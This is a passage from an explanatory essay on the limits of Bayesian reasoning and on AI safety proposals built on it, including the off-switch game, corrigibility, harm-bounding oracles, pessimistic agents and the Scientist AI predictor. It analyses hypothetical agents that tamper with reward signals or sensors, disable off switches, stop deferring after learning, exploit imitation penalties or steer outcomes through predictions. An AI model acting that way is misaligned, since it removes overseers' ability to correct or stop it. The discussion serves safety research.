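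The learner went wrong because it predicted with a weighted average of its hypotheses, which can behave unlike any one of them. The average was very confident about y at x = 0, where half the points were, and it gained more in log score there than it lost by predicting badly elsewhere. In a similar experiment with 50 possible input variables, the learner had a better log score than its best hypothesis over roughly the first 100 observations, but its squared error was about three times as large. Standard updating is therefore fine here for getting a good log score, but not for learning how y depends on x.

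Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data. For each candidate rate, it goes through the observations in order and computes the average log penalty of the individual hypotheses on each one, weighted by the tempered posterior from the earlier observations. It then picks the rate with the lowest total. Because it doesn't use the penalty of the hypotheses' blended prediction, a set of bad hypotheses can no longer score well just because their blend predicts well. On the polynomial data, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did only slightly worse than standard updating when the model was correct. Treating the learning rate as one more unknown and applying Bayes' rule to it did not work.

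Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test as "evilly chosen", and several non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model also had severe problems with it. The experiments therefore show that standard updating can fail badly in a simple problem, but not that it often does.

Tempering also has limits. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once a posterior has concentrated around one hypothesis, the learning rate makes no meaningful difference to its predictions, even if the model is wrong. In the coin example with η = 0.1, the odds after 100 flips are only 2.2 to 1, and the agent gives heads a fairly sensible probability of 0.42. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the odds are back to 2,800 to 1. SafeBayes helped because the standard posterior in those experiments had not concentrated.

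The learning rate is also hard to choose. One recent proposal is to choose it by checking whether data simulated from the tempered posterior resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a simple bell-curve model with known variance, this check gives the same result for every rate.

A more radical remedy is to replace the likelihood. By the identity behind variational inference, the exact posterior is the distribution that best trades off fit to the data, measured by the log penalty, against closeness to the prior. Jewson describes this as a justification for Bayesian updating that doesn't need a true model. One can then use a different penalty. Suppose the engineer has nine readings of 100 grams and a tenth that someone mistyped as 200. With the usual penalty and a flat prior, her posterior is 110 ± 0.3 grams. With a penalty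 that levels off for large errors, she would mostly ignore the tenth reading. This approach keeps the prior and the arithmetic of updating but gives up the idea that the result is what one should believe supposing the evidence is true.

### Theories that are partly true

It is also unclear what an agent's credences mean when it knows all its hypotheses are false. The coin agent, for example, is 99.96% confident in a false statement. Ngo thinks most human knowledge raises the same problem. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he argues that it consists mainly of partly true models, while Bayesians assign credences to propositions that are either true or false.

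Neither Newton's mechanics nor Aristotle's is exactly right, so credence in the exact truth of either should be close to zero. These credences don't reflect the fact that Newton was much nearer the truth. Breaking a model into separate statements can also mislead. "The Earth is a sphere" is roughly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which sounds absurd because the Earth has mountains. Ngo therefore wants to judge models as wholes, by degrees of truth, although he admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of these.

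Bayesians have good answers to part of this. One commenter replied that if someone says a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off she might be, which a probability distribution over the distance answers. Similarly, one can give high credence to the claim that Newton's predictions for a planet will be accurate to within a certain margin. The AI researcher Abram Demski objected in the comments on *Why I'm not a Bayesian* that any formal model can be broken into propositions, just as a computer program consists of bits, even if a single bit means little. Ngo replied to a related criticism with the example of a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend has never thought about whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count, there may be no fact about what he meant. This does limit precision, but the problem seems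 to lie in the friend's words more than in his evidence. In a later review, Ngo regretted having started with degrees of truth.

Ngo's point about new ideas is stronger. He writes that if every physics PhD had contributed even one bit of evidence about how to unify quantum theory with general relativity, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. Most of their work goes into constructing theories, but Bayes' rule only compares theories that somebody already has. Ngo concludes that Bayesianism describes the special case in which the agent has all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is true.

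If the coin's chance of heads were 25%, 50 or more heads in 100 flips would turn up about once in 15 million attempts. A statistician who noticed this would look for another explanation, but the agent wouldn't, because its odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other. If it had reserved a prior of 0.1% for the possibility that the coin has some other bias, with every value equally likely, the odds after the same 100 flips would be about 440 to 1 for this third hypothesis over 25%. So a small prior is enough if the agent can describe the alternative. A prior of 0.1% for "something I haven't thought of" wouldn't work in the same way, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of 50 heads under each hypothesis, and this one doesn't specify it.

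### Uncertainty about mathematics

The ideal agent also cannot learn by thinking, because it is already certain of every logical truth. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent agent's credence in this claim must be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit and gives the claim a credence of 10% is therefore incoherent, although 10% seems the most sensible answer.

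The measures of incoherence discussed earlier don't help her, because she would have to calculate the digit to find the nearest coherent credences. A bookmaker who has calculated it can take her money, but only because he has done more work.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard that takes this into account. They imagine a daily market in shares, each of which pays $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true. The reasoner's credence in a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow process lists theorems one after another. The traders are computer programs that can study all past prices and theorems, but the number of steps they take to choose their trades on day n must not grow faster than some fixed power of n.

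A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. Its prices may still be incoherent on any particular day, and a trader may win a few dollars from it.

Many good properties follow from this requirement. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make 20 cents on each swing, so every price must eventually settle. If a reasoner kept pricing pairs of claims about a program's output at more than $1 in total when both couldn't be true, a trader could profit by selling both shares each time. The reasoner must therefore learn that such claims exclude each other, often well before it can run the program. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must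 approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices the market settles on are fully coherent.

"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets the standard. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one firm, giving each a limited budget and less money to those later in the list. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's trades can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total winnings can then never reach $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

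The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation. It finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". Some of the difficulty would remain with any algorithm, because no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of it. With such a program, we could find out whether any given statement is provable by waiting that long and checking its price, and logicians have proved that no program can decide this for every statement.

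Logical induction keeps numerical credences and the idea that a reasoner shouldn't be open to exploitation. It doesn't require credences to be coherent at each moment or to change only by conditionalization. This makes it a better standard for a limited agent than one that requires certainty about every theorem, because it accounts for the steps that reasoning takes. But it applies only in the very long run. A reasoner could give absurd answers for the first million years and still meet the standard, so it offers little guidance about what to believe today.

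A trader can also bet on a few statements and ignore the rest, which a Bayesian hypothesis can't do. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo suggests that the money traders earn may be the most promising measure of how true a model is. He adds that traders can act strategically toward one another, so they resemble agents more than models.

### An ideal agent that cannot be in its own world

One might hope to avoid misspecification by considering every possible hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in the 1960s. Imagine writing a program at random by flipping a coin for each bit, then running it on a computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a series of observations x is the chance that the output begins with x:

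M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over programs p whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff induction predicts by conditionalizing this prior on what it has seen. Simple patterns have short programs, so they start with higher probabilities. If a k-bit program can describe a predictor, then Solomonoff induction's total log penalty is at most about k bits more than that predictor's, by the earlier argument about the coin agent's penalty. A fair coin has a very short description, so Solomonoff induction would quickly learn to give heads a probability of about one half.

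AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards. It considers every environment that a program can simulate, weights them by Solomonoff's prior and its experience so far, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward. It is probably the most complete mathematical description of an ideal Bayesian agent, and also much the same as what Ngo complained about, a simulator of every possible universe.

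No computer can run AIXI exactly, because some programs run forever without producing output and no method can identify all of them. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate, so this also rules out worlds that contain AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Real agents are part of the world they are trying to understand.

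An agent we could build faces a similar obstacle. If its memory holds a trillion bits, a complete description of the room it is in must include those trillion bits as well as everything else in the room, so the description can't fit in the memory. A program can contain a copy of its own source code, but if it runs the copy to predict its own behavior, the copy runs another copy, and so on, and none of them finishes. Two agents that play rock-paper-scissors by simulating each other never finish, for the same reason.

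So the true world is never among a real agent's detailed hypotheses. The limit on its log penalty still holds, since it doesn't depend on any hypothesis being true. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent's posterior may keep changing forever, its probabilities may not be calibrated, and its conclusions about causes may be wrong. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well, rather than just predicts well, all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

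An agent that can predict its own behaviour also has trouble making choices. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $5. It can't calculate the expected utility of taking the $10, because probabilities conditional on an action are undefined when that action has probability zero. Giving every action a small positive probability doesn't always solve the problem. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent believes that it will turn right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because its circuits would be damaged, so it always turns left, even if the road on the right is better.

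An agent can learn about actions it usually neglects by occasionally choosing at random, as with the slot machines. But the results can mislead an agent whose behavior others can predict. Nobody could predict that a security guard would steal once, at random, but an employer who is a good judge of character won't hire a guard whose policy is to steal. The guard therefore learns little from the random theft about the consequences of such a policy.

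### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, addresses this problem by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions. For example, the set might contain all distributions in which every second flip of a coin lands heads 90% of the time, with no restriction on the other flips. A small agent can use such a hypothesis without modelling the rest of the world, or itself.

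To choose an action, the agent calculates the expected utility under each distribution in the set and looks at the lowest. It then picks the action for which this worst case is best:

choose a to maximize min over P in the set of EU_P(a).

Economists had studied this rule since the 1980s, as a description of how people treat gambles whose odds they don't know.

Suppose the agent with the fair coin considers every chance of heads from 25% to 80% possible, and doesn't assume the chance is the same for every flip. Somebody offers it a $1 bet at even odds. In the worst case, a bet on heads has an expected loss of $0.50 and a bet on tails an expected loss of $0.60, so the agent declines both. The Bayesian with two hypotheses bets on tails and gradually loses nearly everything.

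If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the cautious agent gives up an expected profit of $0.40 on every bet. To avoid this, it can hold many hypotheses of different widths, with a prior over them, and gain confidence in a narrower one as evidence accumulates. The theory aims to guarantee that if a hypothesis is true, even if incomplete, and learning is possible, the agent will eventually do about as well as the best policy could be sure of doing knowing only that hypothesis.

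Updating is more complicated than in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If the agent only conditionalized each distribution in its set, the worst case could change and lead it to abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. So for each distribution, it also tracks how probable the evidence was and how well its plan would have done if the evidence had been different.

This approach keeps probability distributions, expected utility and a prior over hypotheses, but gives up having one credence for each statement. The agent would pay no more than $0.25 for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and would sell one for no less than $0.80. The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent has a single fair price for both buying and selling, so it doesn't apply to an agent that refuses to trade at prices between two limits. The approach's weak point is the choice of the set of distributions, which can be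 so narrow that it leaves out the truth or so wide that the agent turns down almost every trade.

### Agents that predict themselves

The other response is to include the agent in its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian agents that use hypotheses about whole universes to predict both their observations and their own actions. An agent's actions can then be evidence about other agents, which is useful if they resemble it, as two copies of the same AI model do.

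Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. Now suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, and thinks the two choices will match with probability s. It expects to get 3s dollars on average by cooperating and 5 − 4s by defecting, so it should cooperate if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two exact copies that reason this way get $3 each, instead of the $1 each they would get if both treated the other's choice as fixed.

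This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory, and it recommends the action the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action causes, so it should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning as rational for agents that are part of their world. They also prove that a prior like Solomonoff's leads agents to expect some similarity between themselves and others. If one agent takes a million bits to describe, two unrelated agents take two million, but two copies take only slightly more than one million, so universes with copies have a much higher prior probability.

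The agent's predictions can converge on the truth only if its hypotheses include the real universe, with the agent in it. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this in theory with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the device themselves. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. Two agents with such an oracle can predict each other consistently, each taking into account that the other is predicting it, without getting stuck in an endless loop.

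These agents keep more of the Bayesian ideal than infra-Bayesian agents do, including a single prior, precise credences and conditionalization. They don't treat themselves as separate from their environment, so they don't assume that their choices are independent of what similar agents choose. They also have to stay uncertain about their own actions, or they would face the same undefined probabilities as the agent choosing between $5 and $10. The theory relies on the true universe being among the hypotheses, so it doesn't help an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong. A self-predicting agent that considered only biases of 25% and 80% would still become almost certain that the fair coin lands heads a quarter of the time.

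## Safety proposals that rest on probabilistic reasoning

An agent needs a utility function as well as beliefs, and probability theory doesn't supply one, so a perfectly coherent agent can have any goals at all. Suppose a saboteur takes a job at the factory. After two alarms he has the same 77% credence in a fault as an honest operator, and like her he picks the action with the highest expected utility. She stops the machine, but he wants it to break, so he keeps it running. No bookmaker can exploit him, and no other credences are sure to be more accurate than his.

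*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a case in which better beliefs would make no difference. An agent that maximizes expected reward can either shut itself down and receive no further reward, or tamper with its reward signal, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest it could otherwise earn. Unless tampering carries a large penalty or the agent gives future rewards very little weight, it will tamper whatever else it believes, even if all its beliefs are true.

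*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) ties goals and beliefs together more closely by including an agent's preferences in its model of the world. The agent then acts to make the model come true. The paper suggests that an AI could infer other people's models, and so their preferences. But inferring preferences isn't enough to make an AI fulfil them, since a con artist also understands what his victims want. The proposal therefore needs a further requirement that the AI act to fulfil the preferences it infers.

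### A reason to keep the off switch

The best-known proposal gives a robot the goal of serving a person and leaves it uncertain about what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a robot would let her switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20.

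| Robot's choice | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait, if she never makes a mistake | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Wait, if she decides wrongly 5% of the time | 7.4 |

The robot gains 4 by deferring to a person who never errs, because she stops it in exactly the cases where it would do harm. In general, its gain over the next best choice is

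Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) },

which here is the smaller of 8 and 4. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result is a case of a more general theorem, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. It depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence about U. If the robot thought she pressed the switch at random, like a bolt of lightning, waiting would never be better than the best of its other choices.

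People make mistakes, so a robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. If a person errs 5% of the time, the robot should defer to them until its credence that the action is good passes 97.4%. Beyond that point, the person's mistakes would do more harm than their corrections would prevent. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

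Later work extends the analysis to other kinds of belief and error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

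The robot's inference doesn't have to be very exact. If the correct credence is 80%, it can overestimate by 17 percentage points and still make the right choice. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible to be safe, because a robot that knows little about what people want makes poor proposals. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the exact posterior. Adding uncertainty to make it defer reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

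### Certainty in the wrong place

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that is uncertain about what the person wants but has a programming error elsewhere. ("CIRL" is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with her.) The robot can carry out a safe plan, worth 1, or a risky plan, worth

2 − 52θ,

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot thinks the plan is worth 2 or 54.

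The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ but prefers the risky plan either way, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it, because the robot ranks being off (0) below both 2 and 54. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the person's expected payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases bring her at most 2 each, which adds at most 1.9, so she would be better off without the robot.

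Because of this misspecification, the robot can't learn from her objections. The theorem about deferring assumes the robot has the right posterior, but people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong.

Carey examines several repairs. If programmers make the robot obey every shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe plan and switch the robot off when it disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route on which nobody can give the order, it will. Programmers could also give the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it expects to earn by carrying on. This works if the robot loses something by avoiding the switch, but fails if it can gain even slightly, for example by using the switch for spare parts.

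Smitha Milli and colleagues had suggested another repair, in which the robot obeys all orders at first and checks how well it can predict them. If it predicts them badly, it concludes its model is wrong and keeps obeying forever. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, as far as it can tell, but always carries out the bad action, so it will never shut down if shutting down was the good one.

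Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't give a design. As a point about engineering, I think he is right that the probabilistic argument for deference can supplement a switch that works independently but can't replace one.

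### After the robot has learned enough

Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the prior is right. If the robot defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, it may do even better by learning this from them and then no longer deferring.

The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot can disable its switch, study the person for a while, and then judge correctly 99% of the time whether the action is good for her. Doing so is worth 7.88, compared with 7.4 for waiting for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same warning about their own model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

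One reply is that this robot no longer needs a switch, because in the example the person is better off on average if the robot disables it. The reply is good if the robot's hypotheses include what she actually wants. If they don't, the robot may still become confident, settle on the least bad hypothesis, and stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't quite sure what that colour is. The AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but their answers won't make it reconsider the paperclips. Yudkowsky's problem is therefore most serious in combination with Carey's.

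Another reply is that people may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows someone's preferences exactly could choose an action she knows would be disastrous. Her objection would still be useful evidence. This reason for deferring gets weaker as the robot comes to know more about the world than she does.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* raises the possibility that designers could choose a prior that favours deferring to humans. They would be choosing it for its effect on the robot's behaviour rather than because it is a reasonable starting point for learning, and evidence could gradually override it.

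### Planning for the worst plausible theory

A different approach is to have a separate program check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that considers several theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which one, the safe course is to use the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts. The program should leave out theories that are no longer plausible given the evidence.

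Suppose three theories make these predictions about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 4.2%. A program that blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm would allow this action if it used the average. It would block the action if it used the highest figure, because the chance of harm under theory C is above 10%.

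To decide which theories count as plausible, the program ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.04, the program keeps all three theories. With α = 0.1, it drops theory C, and the highest chance of harm under the remaining theories is 2%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

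α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the program always keeps the true theory. The true chance of harm is then never above the highest figure among the theories it keeps.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which on average doesn't grow, like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour him. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying his money by 20, so the true theory's posterior has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. As long as it stays above that level, the program keeps the theory. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, so it also covers an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

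If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, a simpler rule works once there is enough data. The program multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the highest-scoring theory. But the theorem doesn't give a bound on how much data this requires.

The more general guarantee can require extreme caution. Suppose the prior halves with every bit needed to describe a theory, and the true theory takes 100 bits. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³², so even an extremely improbable theory can block an action. Designers also don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior probability and can't be sure they have chosen a small enough α.

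Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. There were only 1,024 possible theories, so the program could calculate the posterior exactly. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 plays, a very small α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, while an α near 1 allowed frequent explosions. At values in between, the pessimistic program did about as well as one that averaged over the posterior. The limit on each action's risk also has to be strict, because if every play has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 plays is 93%.

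The pessimistic program is also much more sensitive to errors in inference. Suppose an approximation leaves out theory C and scales up the other two. Its total variation distance from the exact posterior is only 0.05, so the average chance of harm can't change by more than 5 percentage points. It falls from 4.2% to 1.3%. But the highest chance of harm falls from 60% to 2%. Variational inference and particle filters with few particles are prone to this kind of error. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem, and add that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the program underestimates.

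The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the hypotheses. Otherwise, even the theories that fit the data best may underestimate a particular danger.

Pessimism helps with one difficult problem, sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. The theories agree as long as the sensor works, so data collected during that time cannot distinguish them. A pessimistic program that keeps both theories can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided that the first theory counts tampering as harm.

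### Pessimistic agents and imitators

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent. It calculates the expected reward of each plan under every plausible model of the world, then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. Because pessimism means the agent rarely tries anything new, it can hand control to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that if the true model is among the agent's hypotheses and the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, it will, with high probability, not cause any event of a kind that has never happened before. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less.

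The designers don't need to list every possible disaster in advance, which is a major advantage. But the agent still pursues whatever reward they gave it, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of harm that have happened before. The guarantee also depends on the agent keeping the true model among those it considers plausible, so inference that drops improbable models can undermine the guarantee just as it undermines the harm bound.

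Another way to keep an agent safe is to make it stay close to what a trusted person would do. AI developers use a version of this when they train language models by trial and error and penalize the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, which learned to predict human text. In 2024 Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Stuart Russell argued that this becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the model it must stay close to is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts the trusted person by averaging over hypotheses about her.

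This follows from the earlier limit on how much worse a Bayesian can predict than any one of its hypotheses. An agent can behave forever as a hypothesis with weight w predicts, with a total penalty of at most −log w. Suppose the agent reaches a situation in which nobody has observed the person, and the imitator gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that she would now pursue a high score by any means. The agent can then do so for a total penalty of about 20 bits, which averages 0.002 bits per action over 10,000 actions.

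If the person would never behave this way, the divergence from her actual behaviour would be infinite. But an imitator with no data on her in that situation can't rule the behaviour out. More exact inference wouldn't solve the problem, because the exact posterior should also give some probability to behaviour that it can't rule out. Leaving that probability limits a Bayesian's prediction errors, but it also gives the agent room to misbehave.

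Cohen and colleagues again propose pessimism as the remedy. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it, rather than an average, and the agent asks for help when this leaves it without a good option. The agent then can't take an action if even one plausible hypothesis implies that the person never would. This is safer, but the agent may have to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations.

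### A predictor without goals

LawZero, an AI safety organization that Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to avoid the problem of goals by building a system that only makes predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind this system, called Scientist AI. The paper specifies requirements for the system rather than a complete design, and has no experiments.

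The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. Its training data separate facts from claims. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the data record only that someone wrote it there. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. The training target is the posterior given a fixed dataset, and designers can choose any training objective whose only minimum is that exact posterior. They should not start from an existing language model, because it has already learned to imitate people.

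A network that learned only who said what would be of limited use, so a second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the data. Whenever someone has claimed X, it must include "X is true" among them, and the Predictor gives each statement a probability. There are then two ways to answer a question *y* in a context *x*. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over explanations *z*:

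P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | z, x).

The exact posterior gives the same answer both ways, so a model's two answers should agree more closely as training brings it closer to that posterior. In Potash's test, current models without this training varied widely in how closely their two answers agreed. Agreement doesn't guarantee that either answer is right.

Accuracy also does not guarantee that a predictor has no goals, because predictions can influence what happens. In an example from the paper, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor announces a probability of "up" between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor that announced 75% whenever the number was below 10, and 25% whenever it was above, would steer the number toward 10 without making a bad forecast.

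To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it must never reward a predictor for the effects of its published answers. Designers therefore can't use later outcomes to adjust the predictor or to choose between versions of it. Formally, training must treat futures alike if they are indistinguishable under the prior. In the example, an invariant predictor that pushes the number up at +5 must push it down equally at −5, so it can't steer toward 10 from every starting value. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer toward 0, because flipping the sign leaves 0 unchanged. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

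That program also acts as a guardrail. Before it releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

If the Predictor matched the exact posterior, the system would be safe by the posterior's own estimates, provided that the guardrail limits the total risk from all answers. Limiting the risk from each answer separately may not be enough. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01 and these effects added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%.

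A real Predictor will only approximate the posterior, so the paper's main theorem concerns imperfect ones. It sorts all possible Predictors into groups with similar training losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. Then

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

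This is simple arithmetic, so everything depends on how large C and R are.

The argument for a small R is that a catastrophe would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, which could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail missed 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

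Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the figure could be far higher. Neural networks generalize, so one that has wrongly learned that calm-sounding messages are safe could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had learned this, R would be at least 0.001. The paper's appendix acknowledges this kind of failure, noting that the estimate can break down if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

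The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harmful outcomes, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. That is plausible, but dangerous Predictors could still share some feature that training favours for other reasons. Even if R were 10⁻²⁰, an increase by a factor of 10¹⁷ would raise the limit to one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Testers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

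This theorem applies at every stage of training, so unlike the pessimistic program's guarantee, it doesn't require nearly exact inference. But it relies on assumptions about neural networks and how they learn, which probability theory can't justify. It also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The guardrail can fail to block a hazard if the posterior assigns it too little probability. The argument for accuracy requires at least one correct causal model among the hypotheses. The Predictor might also contain knowledge that it can't express in words, a problem that the paper only partly addresses.

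Finally, the theorem covers only goals that might arise inside the Predictor, not the goals of its users or of agents they build around it. A saboteur could use an honest Predictor to find out which of the factory's machines is most likely to break, just as the operator could.
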